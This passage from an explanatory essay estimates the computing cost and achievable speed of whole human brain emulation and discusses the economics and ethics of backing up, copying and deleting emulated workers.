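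Faster processors alone won't solve this problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has improved about threefold, memory bandwidth (the rate at which data move between memory and processor) 1.6-fold, and the links between chips 1.4-fold. If these trends continued for ten years, processing speed would rise 243-fold, memory bandwidth only about tenfold, and the links about fivefold. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would therefore give too early a date for affordable emulation.

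Andregg (2023), in *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, divides the requirement into memory, processors and the links between them. He suggests that the task may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough, but he considers connectivity a significant challenge. By a rough calculation, the chips would exchange 170 trillion messages per second if every synapse were on a different chip from the neuron that drives it and each neuron fired once per second. At 8 bytes per message, each of 25,000 chips would have to receive 54 gigabytes per second. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip would greatly reduce this traffic, but messages along the brain's long axons would still have to travel between chips.

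### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of the updates in the detailed model are unnecessary. If neurons fire one to three times per second on average, a typical synapse receives a spike in at most three of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and then calculates how the synapse changed since its last update.

Suppose a synapse's temporary boost fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, and the next spike arrives after 500 milliseconds. A step-by-step program would reduce the boost slightly every 0.1 milliseconds, 5,000 times in all. An event-driven program gets the same result by multiplying the boost once by e^(−500/200), or about 0.08. Each event-driven update takes about 100 operations, mostly to calculate three exponentials like this one.

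| FLOP/s needed | Every synapse at every step | Event-driven, 1 spike per second | Event-driven, 3 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synapse | 80,000 | 100 | 300 |
| All synapses | 1.36 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 5.1 × 10^16 |
| All neurons | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^17 |

Event-driven synapses reduce the computation for synapses by a factor of 800 or 270, but they reduce the total by a factor of only 44 or 40. The neurons' voltages and ion channels change continuously, so the program must still update them at every step. Even if synapses needed no computation, the total would fall at most 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven synapses to save several orders of magnitude even in this model, which is more than these numbers allow.

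The saving in practice would probably be smaller still. Chips read memory fastest when the data are next to each other, but one spike affects about 2,000 synapses scattered across memory. The memo cites tests on a single chip in which event-driven synapses lost about two-thirds of the benefit of the parallel hardware. It suggests that sending spikes between tens of thousands of chips could slow the simulation by another factor of two to five, but nobody has published a test at that scale. The memo estimates an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, and the top of that range is slightly above the 47-fold limit.

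Event-driven simulation also greatly reduces the data traffic. If each spike requires the chip to read and rewrite 64 bytes per synapse, the total is 11 petabytes per second when neurons average one spike per second, or 33 petabytes per second when they average three. But a chip reading from scattered memory locations may reach only 10 to 30 per cent of its top reading speed. Depending on these assumptions, the model would need 12,000 to 109,000 H100s to move the data. The memo concludes that bandwidth would no longer be the limit, but this is true only in the lower part of that range.

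### Chips and dollars per hour

If bandwidth is not the limit, the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory the synapses need. The memo's appendices are rough calculations that its author made with Claude, an AI model, so they need checking. The table below recalculates the number of chips by dividing the memory by 80 gigabytes and assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour. All four cases include learning.

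| Assumptions | Memory | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, every synapse kept | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, every synapse kept | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 43% of the data removed | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, 71% of the data removed | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | $25,000 |

The memo rounds the last three rows to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 chips, costing $80,000, $40,000 and $20,000 per hour. Its division is otherwise right. But its estimate that the arithmetic would need only about 5,000 chips counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, as less work and again as faster chips. The correct figure is about 10,000, which is still no more than the number needed for memory in any of these cases.

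The two cheapest cases assume that engineers can delete weak synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Removing them might do little harm at first, since a few strong synapses can have more effect than many weak ones. However, a synapse that is weak today might become strong after the emulated chemist learns something. The hibernating mice lost large synapses just as readily as weak ones, so that experiment doesn't show that weak synapses are expendable. For an emulation that has to learn, $88,000 per hour is a safer estimate than $25,000.

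El Capitan, one of the world's largest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so it could just about hold one learning emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such a supercomputer typically costs $600 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $14,000 per hour, not counting electricity or staff. Owning the hardware could therefore be several times cheaper than renting it, if the owner kept it in constant use.

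Newer chips have more memory, but they might not reduce the cost much. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could hold the 3.5 petabytes needed for every synapse, and about 7,000 could hold the 2 petabytes needed with pruning. But the B300's ordinary arithmetic circuits are only slightly faster than the H100's, so the pruned emulation would need about 9,000 chips to do the arithmetic. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost about $61,000 per hour with every synapse and $45,000 with pruning, compared with $88,000 and $50,000 on H100s.

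These estimates assume much better software than anyone has demonstrated. In 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, and according to the memo, their model ran about 120 times slower than a brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has roughly 6,500 times as many synapses.

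### Matching the brain's abilities by any method

A much lower figure is often cited in discussions of brains and computers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. He found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The detailed model needs 14,000 times his central figure, or about 300 times with event-driven synapses.

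Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough for a machine to do what people can do, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. He was not estimating how much it would take to copy a particular brain. For example, a calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers with very few operations because it uses an efficient method. An emulation of a person multiplying them in her head would have to compute the activity of her billions of neurons, including those involved in unrelated things, such as her posture.

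The comparison is still somewhat relevant to emulation, because one of Carlsmith's methods was to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. If a simple model is enough, an emulation could also need far less computing power than the detailed model, provided that the simple model preserves a particular person's memories and way of learning.

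Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs. Fifteen H100s could supply 10^15 FLOP/s with their ordinary circuits, but they have only 1.2 terabytes of memory in total. Storing even one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 170 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 2,000 H100s. An emulation that keeps every synapse would therefore remain expensive even if it needed as little arithmetic as Carlsmith suggests.

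### Electricity and brain-like chips

A human brain uses about 20 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so the 25,000 chips in the case with moderate pruning could draw 17.5 megawatts, almost 900,000 times as much as the brain. Cooling and other equipment would add to this.

But electricity would be only a small part of the cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the chips would cost $1,400 per hour, compared with $50,000 per hour to rent them. A more energy-efficient chip would therefore save little money unless it was also cheaper to make.

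Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save energy by placing memory next to the circuits that use it and doing most of their work only when spikes arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe Hala Point, a system Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories that has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would provide enough neurons for a human brain, but providing enough synapses would take more than 1,300. Each system draws up to 2,600 watts, so the larger set would draw up to about 3.5 megawatts.

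That would be a fifth of the power the H100s need, but still about 170,000 times what a brain uses. The comparison also favours Hala Point, because its synapses store much less information than those in the detailed model. If such simple synapses were good enough, ordinary chips could use them too, and save memory and power. The neurons in the detailed model need updating at every step, so hardware that saves energy by waiting for spikes would save less energy on them.

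## How much faster than a brain an emulation could think

A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip switches billions of times a second. A chip running at 2 gigahertz switches ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. Even the fastest axons carry signals at only about 120 metres per second, while an optical fibre carries them at about two-thirds the speed of light, which is more than a million times faster. People often argue that a mind running on chips could therefore think thousands or even millions of times faster than a person.

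In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example was an emulation running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, such an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

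Hanson made a more modest guess in *The Age of Em*, that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person. He reasoned that the brain's neurons all work in parallel, so an owner could speed up an emulation by spreading it over more processors. Over a wide range of speeds, the cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed.

### Why fast chips don't make a fast brain model

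A computer needs many operations to do the work of one neuron, whereas the popular argument compares a neuron with a single switch. In the detailed model from the previous section, updating one neuron takes 345 operations, and the program does this 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. A circuit that completed two billion operations per second could therefore simulate only about 580 neurons in real time, even without their synapses.

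Each neuron in the brain also has its own machinery, and all the neurons work at once. If engineers spread an emulation over 25,000 H100 chips, each chip would have to simulate about 3.4 million neurons. Each chip has thousands of arithmetic circuits, so each circuit would have to handle hundreds of neurons in turn.

The chips also depend on one another. When a neuron on one chip fires, the chips that hold its target neurons have to receive the spike before they simulate the moment when it takes effect, so the slowest chip can hold up all the others.

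### The time available for each step

To run the detailed model N times faster than a brain, the computer has to complete 10,000 × N steps per second of real time, which leaves 100/N microseconds for each step.

Updating 3.4 million neurons takes about 1.2 billion operations. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers can do this in about 9 microseconds.

| Speed-up factor | Time per step (microseconds) | Time left after updating the neurons |
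|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | None |

In the remaining time, the chips have to exchange spikes and update the synapses that receive them. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of fast brain simulations, puts the delay of a supercomputer network at about 5 microseconds for older equipment and 0.5 for modern equipment. With 25,000 chips, many messages would also have to pass through several switches. At 5 times the brain's speed, there is enough time for the exchanges and updates. At 10 times there is almost none, and at 100 times the network delay alone could use up the whole step.

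The 2026 memo that supplied many of the previous section's figures uses this reasoning to conclude that an emulation on current hardware could run up to about five times faster than a brain, and that ten times faster is unlikely.

### Is five times realistic?

The memo's estimate looks too high for the hardware it assumes, mainly because reading synapses from memory takes too long. With moderate pruning, each of the 25,000 chips holds about 3.9 billion synapses. If neurons fire once per second on average, about 390,000 of these synapses receive a spike in each step. The chip has to read 64 bytes for each one, or 25 megabytes in total, which takes 8 microseconds at its top reading speed. Scattered reads would probably run at 10 to 30 per cent of that speed and take 28 to 83 microseconds.

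That would limit the speed-up factor to between 1.2 and 3.6, even if the chip did everything else at the same time. If neurons fired three times per second, the limit would be between 0.4 and 1.2, so the emulation might think more slowly than a person.

Two other problems make a factor of 5 harder to reach. The voltages may need 32-bit numbers, in which case updating the neurons takes 18 of the 20 microseconds available. Graphics chips also lose time whenever they start a new piece of a program. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per start, and one of the simulators they reviewed needs four starts per step, which alone limits the speed-up to about 10. Better software could reduce the number of starts by combining some of these pieces.

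The memo is too strict in assuming that every chip must wait for every other chip at each step. Signals in a brain take time to travel along axons, so a spike often has no effect on its target until many steps later. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used this delay in a simulation of 86 billion neurons on a Chinese supercomputer. Messages in the model had an average of 76 steps to arrive, though some had only one. The program sends the urgent spikes first and delivers the others while the processors work on the next steps. This improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59 to 262 per cent over the usual method, in which every processor receives a large amount of irrelevant data.

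Longer time steps would help less than one might expect. With steps of 1 millisecond, the computer would update each neuron a tenth as often, but it would still have to deliver the same number of spikes per second of brain activity. The model would also be less accurate. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) found that after one second, the neuron voltages they simulated with 1-millisecond steps differed by about 5 per cent from those simulated with much shorter steps, and that the errors tended to grow over time. They considered this acceptable for matching brain scans, but an emulation would have to run for months.

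Finally, the memo sets the number of chips by how much memory the emulation needs. An owner who wanted more speed could rent more chips, so the speed limit depends partly on price. But extra chips help only if they save more time on calculation than they add in communication.

### How fast simulations have run

Lu and colleagues' simulation, published in 2024, ran up to 120 times slower than a brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. One second of brain activity took 119 seconds to compute at an average of 30 spikes per second per neuron, 79 seconds at 15 and 65 seconds at 7. The average in a real brain is probably lower still, and extending the trend to one spike per second gives about 55 seconds.

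The model was much simpler than an emulation would be. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third as many as a human brain, and left out learning and the travel time of signals. Each 1-millisecond step took at least 65 milliseconds to compute, thousands of times longer than a typical network delay, so the delay of a single message can't have been the main problem. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowness to the amount of data moving through memory and between chips, and to the uneven spread of neurons and synapses, which gives some chips much more work than others. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that no technology then available could simulate nearly all of a human brain, with realistic wiring, faster than real time.

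Feng and colleagues' simulation is larger, with 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 machines. It performed 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1 per cent of the machines' theoretical maximum, which suggests that the processors spent most of their time on something other than arithmetic. To save memory, they developed a way to recreate synapses from a random-number formula whenever a spike arrives. This works for invented wiring, but an emulation would have to store a particular person's synapses.

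Small networks have run much faster. Researchers often compare machines by simulating the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. The model has about 77,000 simple neurons and 300 million fixed synapses. The results below come from Senk and colleagues' review and from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026), which reports the current record.

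| Year | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 0.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a brain-inspired machine | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 computers with newer processors | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM cluster of 345 reconfigurable chips | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 gaming graphics card | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 20 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore AI chips | 22.7 |

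The model became more than 50 times faster in eight years, partly because of better software. SpiNNaker first ran this model 20 times slower than real time. A year later, the same type of hardware ran it in real time because programmers had found a better way to divide the work.

The Graphcore chips are fast because each of their 5,888 processor cores has its own small memory, which it can read in six clock cycles. The chips run the model at 22.7 times real time, so they can simulate a day of activity in about an hour. But the model's synapses don't learn, and Senk and colleagues expect learning to slow such simulations.

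### Why the small machines don't scale up

The four Graphcore chips have less than 4 gigabytes of this fast memory in total, and the model nearly fills it. If every four chips hold 300 million synapses, emulating a human brain would take about 2.3 million chips, and more if the synapses had to store the extra data needed for learning.

Those chips would have to exchange spikes. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the speed-up factor fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. A larger model would give each chip more to do, so it might benefit more from additional chips. But 2.3 million chips is a very large step up from four, and Schöfmann and colleagues report that networks only ten times bigger are already hard to fit.

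Uneven work is also a problem. In their four-chip version, a typical thread (one of six streams of work on each core) handles about 2.7 active synapses per step, but they estimate that the busiest thread handles about 18. All the cores must wait for that thread to finish before continuing.

Analogue hardware avoids time steps. In BrainScaleS-1, a machine from Heidelberg University, each model neuron has its own electrical circuit, whose voltage follows equations like those that describe a real neuron. The circuit's parts are tiny, so it reacts about 10,000 times faster than a living cell. A voltage that would take 20 milliseconds to fade in the brain fades in 2 microseconds on the chip. Senk and colleagues describe a version of the small cortical model that ran on this machine at 10,000 times real time.

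This is the best evidence for the popular argument, since it shows that electronics can do a neuron's work thousands of times faster when every neuron has its own circuit. However, the researchers had to shrink the model. BrainScaleS-1 is a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many separate chips, with 43 million synapses, about a seventh of what the full model needs. A human brain would need about four million such wafers. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, so the small cortical model would need more than 2,000 of them, by Schöfmann and colleagues' estimate, and a human brain about 1.3 billion.

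The wafers would also have to send spikes to one another 10,000 times faster than the brain does. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two brain regions, it would have to travel between the wafers that represent them in one microsecond. Feng and colleagues measured slightly more than one microsecond for a single hop on their supercomputer's network.

### Hardware built for one brain

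All the digital machines in the table were designed for many kinds of work, or at least for many kinds of network. An emulation always runs the same kind of model, so engineers could build circuits that update neurons without starting new programs, keep the synapses in memory beside those circuits, and add dedicated hardware to route spikes. They could also put neurons that communicate often on the same chip. Lu and colleagues reduced the heaviest traffic between chips by up to half through placement alone.

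Senk and colleagues think specialised digital machines could plausibly run the small cortical model 100 times faster than real time if manufacturers built them with smaller transistors. They suggest ordinary processors and graphics chips would struggle to reach even 10 times real time without much better algorithms. But the forecast is for a model of 77,000 neurons, and nobody has shown that a machine simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons could reach the same speed.

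The speed of light also limits how fast an emulation could run, but only at higher speeds. Suppose again that a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross the brain. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, the computer would have 10 microseconds to deliver it, enough time for light to travel 2 kilometres through optical fibre. A large data centre would therefore be small enough, provided that its switches added little delay and that neurons with faster connections were simulated much closer together. At a factor of a million, light would travel only 2 metres, so nearly the whole emulation would have to fit inside a machine about that size.

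Power use also rises with speed. Schöfmann and colleagues' chips use about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reaches a synapse. With 170 trillion synapses each receiving one spike per second, an equally efficient emulation of a human brain would use 2.2 megawatts at normal speed and 2.2 gigawatts at 1,000 times that speed, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. At a million times normal speed, even a machine as efficient as the brain would use 20 megawatts, and that heat would have to escape from a space the size of a small room.

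Running an emulation 1,000 times faster than a brain looks physically possible, but no digital brain model of any useful size has been shown to run at close to that speed. Bostrom's million-fold speedup would require hardware far more efficient and far more compact than any that exists.

### What speed costs

The cost of a subjective hour is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the speed-up factor. At first, running faster saves money. If the 25,000 chips that cost $50,000 per hour could run the emulation twice as fast, each subjective hour would cost $25,000, because the owner would rent the memory for only half as long.

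Once the chips can't run any faster, speeding up the emulation requires more of them. If doubling the number of chips doubles the emulation's speed, each subjective hour costs the same, as Hanson assumed for a wide range of speeds. If doubling them makes the emulation only one and a half times as fast, each subjective hour costs a third more. Three measurements show that the speedup from adding chips can vary widely.

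| Model | Increase in hardware | Change in speed | Change in cost per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 machines | 3.8 times faster | 6% more |
| Feng and colleagues, half a brain | 9,216 to 18,432 machines | 1.5 times faster | About 30% more |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, small cortical model | 4 to 8 chips | 31% slower | 190% more |

Hanson's assumption held up well for the largest model, but only while each machine had enough to calculate. In the half-brain model, each machine had less to calculate and had to wait for communication to finish. The same problem would arise as an emulation's owner added chips to speed it up, because each chip would simulate a smaller piece of the brain. The cost per subjective hour would eventually rise steeply, but no experiment has found at what speed that would happen for a full human emulation.

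### Life at high speed

To an emulated chemist running at 1,000 times human speed, the outside world would seem almost frozen.

| Event | Clock time | As felt at a factor of 5 | As felt at a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal to the far side of the Earth | At least 67 milliseconds | A third of a second | 67 seconds |
| A short sentence from a human colleague | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 50 minutes |
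| Spinning a sample in a centrifuge | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 1 week |
| A large computer calculation | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 weeks |
| An experiment | 30 days | 5 months | 82 years |

An emulation running 5 times as fast as a brain could still work with human colleagues, though she would find them slow. At 1,000 times, normal conversation would be impossible, and she would probably exchange written messages with people while doing other things. She could also have the computer slow her down or pause her while she waited for a result.

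A sped-up emulation would find it easiest to work with others running at the same speed, but they would have to be nearby. Suppose a conversation feels natural when the signal's round trip takes no more than a tenth of a second as the speakers experience it. For emulations running 1,000 times faster than a brain, that is a tenth of a millisecond of clock time, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel 10 kilometres and back. Two such emulations on different continents could exchange messages, but the delay would be too long for a natural conversation.

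Her tools would also seem slower. A 2-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 2 megahertz, about as fast as a home computer from around 1980. If her work depended on large calculations, such as predicting how molecules fold, she would lose much of the benefit of thinking faster unless she could also get much more computing power.

High speed would make it quicker to test whether an emulation learns properly. A fault in the learning rules that took three subjective months to appear would show up in about two hours at a factor of 1,000. But an emulation running at that speed for a year would accumulate a thousand years of experience. No human brain has stored that much, and nobody knows whether a faithful copy of one could do so without forgetting its earlier training or becoming mentally inflexible.

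Running an emulation faster doesn't make it think better. An emulated chemist who misunderstands a reaction would reach the same wrong conclusion sooner. She would have more time to check her work, read widely and try other approaches, and for many problems this might look much like greater intelligence. But if she couldn't solve a problem in one lifetime, extra lifetimes would help only if she kept having new ideas.

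## Backups, copies and many versions of one worker

If an emulation can't run much faster than a brain, her owner can get more work from her by running a second copy at the same time. Copying her and backing her up both start with saving her whole state.

### Saving and restoring

To save an emulation, the computer has to record everything that will affect what she does next. That includes each neuron's voltage and the state of its ion channels, the strength of each synapse, and the variables that control how the synapse is changing. It also includes spikes that have left one neuron but haven't yet reached the next. If she works in a virtual laboratory, the computer has to save that too, or a flask she was holding won't be there when she is restarted.

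These records must all come from the same moment. Suppose chip A saves its neurons at step 1,000 and chip B at step 1,010. If a neuron on A sent a spike to B between those steps, B's record includes the effect, and after a restart A will send the spike again. A spike that went from B to A in that interval will be lost. The simplest solution is to let every chip finish the same step, pause them all, save, and continue.

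The pause could be short, because each chip saves only its own share of the data, and the emulation would notice only that the clock had jumped. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory would need 40 seconds to save it all.

Sending the file somewhere else takes longer. An emulation that keeps every synapse takes up about 3.5 petabytes (2.8 × 10^16 bits), so sending it over a 1-terabit-per-second link would take about 8 hours. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the file would cost $70,000 a month, which is less than the $88,000 needed to rent the chips to run her for an hour.

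In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations can afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At human speed that means 288 saves a day, and keeping one day's complete saves would cost about $20 million a month. An owner would more likely overwrite most of them, or store only the lasting changes since the last full save.

An emulation would need to be saved often, because large computers break down often. If each chip failed once in ten years on average, an emulation running on 44,000 chips would lose one about every two hours, along with about two million neurons. A spare chip could load the missing part from the last save, but all the other chips would have to go back to that save too, or the parts would no longer match.

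Backups also let an owner undo gradual damage. If a faulty learning rule left an emulated chemist confused after three months, engineers could restore an earlier version and correct the rule. They could also try a risky change, such as simulating a drug's effect, and restore the backup if it harmed her. Hanson expects emulations to become mentally inflexible within a few subjective centuries, and an old backup would provide a younger version of the same person.

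The restored chemist would lose everything she had learned since the save. If she ran at five times human speed and her owner saved her once a day, a failure could erase up to five subjective days. Her notes would survive, but she would lose the skill she had gained and any hunches she hadn't written down. Her colleagues would also remember conversations with her that she did not.

### One education, many workers

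Today, ten laboratories that each need a catalysis specialist have to find ten people who have spent years learning the subject. With emulations, one person could learn it and ten copies could start work. In his interview with io9, Hanson imagined training one emulation as a good lawyer and then making a billion copies of her.

Suppose an emulated chemist spends five subjective years learning a new field, for 2,000 hours a year. At $40,000 per subjective hour, a figure discussed below, her training costs $400 million, not counting time for sleep. A single emulation would have to do a great deal of valuable work to repay that. If 1,000 copies share the cost, it comes to $400,000 each, the cost of running one copy for ten hours. In 1994 Hanson compared this to software, where a company charges more than the cost of an extra copy to recover what it spent on development.

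Copying also lets one exceptional person fill many posts. Hanson thinks the first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, since their training is already complete, and that later scans would favour young people, who learn better. Owners could copy a whole team. Five chemists who already know one another's strengths could work at twenty sites, though this would take 100 emulations.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests using copies to improve training. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as the starting point for the next round. Because the copies start out identical, differences in their results would come from the teaching or from chance, not from talent. Shulman also suggests testing changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs, surgery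 or genetic modification, though he expects most of these to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

Such experiments would be very expensive on present hardware. At $40,000 an hour per copy, teaching 1,000 copies for 100 hours each would cost $4 billion. And Shulman acknowledges that a method that works for copies of one chemist might not work for anyone else.

Hanson's 1994 essay also imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more copies of her exist. An investor offers to lend a new copy the money for her hardware. The lawyer agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. The copies compete for work, so wages fall, and the copying continues until wages reach the lowest level that any such lawyer will accept. A large share of the profession could then be copies of one person.

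In the 2016 book, he estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware once 1,000 scanned people competed for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

### Copies that last an hour

Shulman also proposes saving an emulation regularly and picking the save from when she was working at her best. For each short task, the owner would start a new copy from that save, let her do the task while fresh, and then delete her. Shulman thinks this could raise productivity severalfold for tasks of under an hour.

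Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work in an economy of emulations. He estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Part of the saving arises because a copy who exists only while working needs no hardware time for sleep or leisure. Hanson guesses that a permanent emulation might work 12 hours of each subjective day, so half of her hardware time would go on rest and leisure.

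Spurs could also check confidential information without leaking it. A copy of a chemist could examine a rival company's unpublished data inside a sealed computer, send out a single "yes" or "no" about whether a claim was true, and then end without a chance to reveal anything else.

If the save is on drives beside the chips, it loads in 40 seconds, so even a copy that runs for only an hour loses little time in starting. Transferring the save over a 1-terabit link takes 8 hours.

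Hanson acknowledges that spurs, or short-lived copies, give up the chance to learn from their tasks. That would do little harm if the task were to check a proof or look for errors in a table. But if a spur of a chemist saw something odd in an hour-long analysis, she would leave behind only a written report, and the next copy would start without her sense of what had looked wrong. Shulman proposes letting an emulation learn what the job requires, saving her again, and making the spurs from the new save. This works only if someone knows in advance what the spurs need to learn, which researchers are often still trying to find out.

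### Whether copies would agree to stop

All this assumes that copies accept deletion. Shulman defines a "superorganism" as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that competition would favour such groups. If wages had fallen close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a group outbid its rivals for computers, and emulations who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A group could also test the loyalty of one saved version thoroughly and then use fresh copies of it, replacing them before their values changed.

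In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that ordinary property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of these benefits more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would receive certain resources and end when they ran out. He also argues that relying on short-lived copies of one central version could greatly reduce innovation.

A contract made beforehand might not stop a copy from objecting to being ended. Both versions remember agreeing to it, but one wakes up as the copy with an hour to live. She might ask for more time, work badly or refuse to cooperate. Hanson thinks many emulations would regard being ended as forgetting, like forgetting a party after getting drunk. This is easier to believe of a copy who has existed for an hour than of one who has spent a year on a project and made friends.

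People disagree about whether a person survives as a copy. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that an upload would be only a copy, and that the original person would not survive as the upload. Michael Cerullo argues that one person can continue along several branches. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. As Shulman notes, the question did not cover two copies who exist at the same time, which is the usual case when an owner deletes one.

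An owner could choose people who hold the more convenient view. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson's own reasoning should lead employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) argues that emulations might be less rational than Hanson expects, since they would be copies of people. Choosing copies for obedience could harm research, because a laboratory also needs people who tell its director when she is wrong.

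Pausing a copy instead of deleting her might be easier to accept, and Hanson suggests that spurs could retire to a much slower speed. But storing a full file costs $840,000 a year, even if the copy never runs. If only 1 per cent of her data differed from the original's, storing just the differences would cost $8,400 a year.

Consent also gives little protection if the owner can ignore it. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* points out that whoever controls a digital person's virtual surroundings could have almost unlimited power over her, and argues for enforced basic rights.

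### Shared blind spots

Suppose solving a problem requires an unusual idea, and any one expert has a 5 per cent chance of having it. If 100 experts think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent.

Now suppose an emulated chemist also succeeds with 5 per cent of such problems. Her way of thinking cannot solve nine out of ten of them, so no copy of her can either. Each copy has an even chance of solving any problem in the other tenth. Making more copies can therefore raise the success rate to at most 10 per cent.

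| Number of researchers | Copies of one chemist | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |

The invented numbers exaggerate the contrast, because real experts learn from the same textbooks and share many assumptions. But the example shows why a different expert could add a great deal even when the thousandth copy might add almost nothing.

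Copies would also be poor at checking one another, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. If n reviewers make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their judgements is as accurate as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies would be about as accurate as two independent reviewers.

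Copies are much more useful when a problem is hard because of the amount of work it takes. A thousand copies could each study a different candidate catalyst, and it wouldn't matter that they all used the same approach. Owners could also train copies differently, and Hanson expected members of a very large family of copies to try hard to differ from one another. Even so, a copy who spent five years learning physics would have started with the same memories and habits as the others, and those five years would cost as much as anyone else's.

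### Why copies can't pool what they learn

Once two copies have different experiences, their synapses change in different ways. No known method can combine their memories into one working brain.

Suppose a synapse has a strength of 1.0 when a brain is copied. One copy learns about enzymes, which raises the strength to 1.6. The other learns about polymers, which lowers it to 0.4. The average is 1.0, so the merged brain keeps neither change at this synapse. Adding both changes to the original strength gives the same result. Other synapses may exist in only one copy. Since each memory involves many synapses, and each synapse may take part in many memories, merging could also damage things that both copies knew before they separated.

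In his reply to Shulman, Hanson says that the emulation who is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a copy who has adapted to it. So an owner may have to choose between one flexible version and many specialists who can't merge back into one person. In 1994 he thought people might eventually learn to merge copies, but only with a much better understanding of the brain's high-level organisation.

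Until then, copies would have to share discoveries by talking and writing, as other researchers do. At first they would communicate unusually well, because each would know what the others already understood and what they meant by an odd phrase. This advantage would shrink as the copies diverged.

### Theft and tampering

Anyone who steals a copy of an emulation also gets everything the emulation knows, including passwords and its employer's secrets. Hanson warned in 1994 that losing one copy to pirates could lead to millions of enslaved copies, and suggested that emulations might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct. Shulman thinks the incentive to pirate emulations would be greater than for any software today, because emulated workers would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does now.

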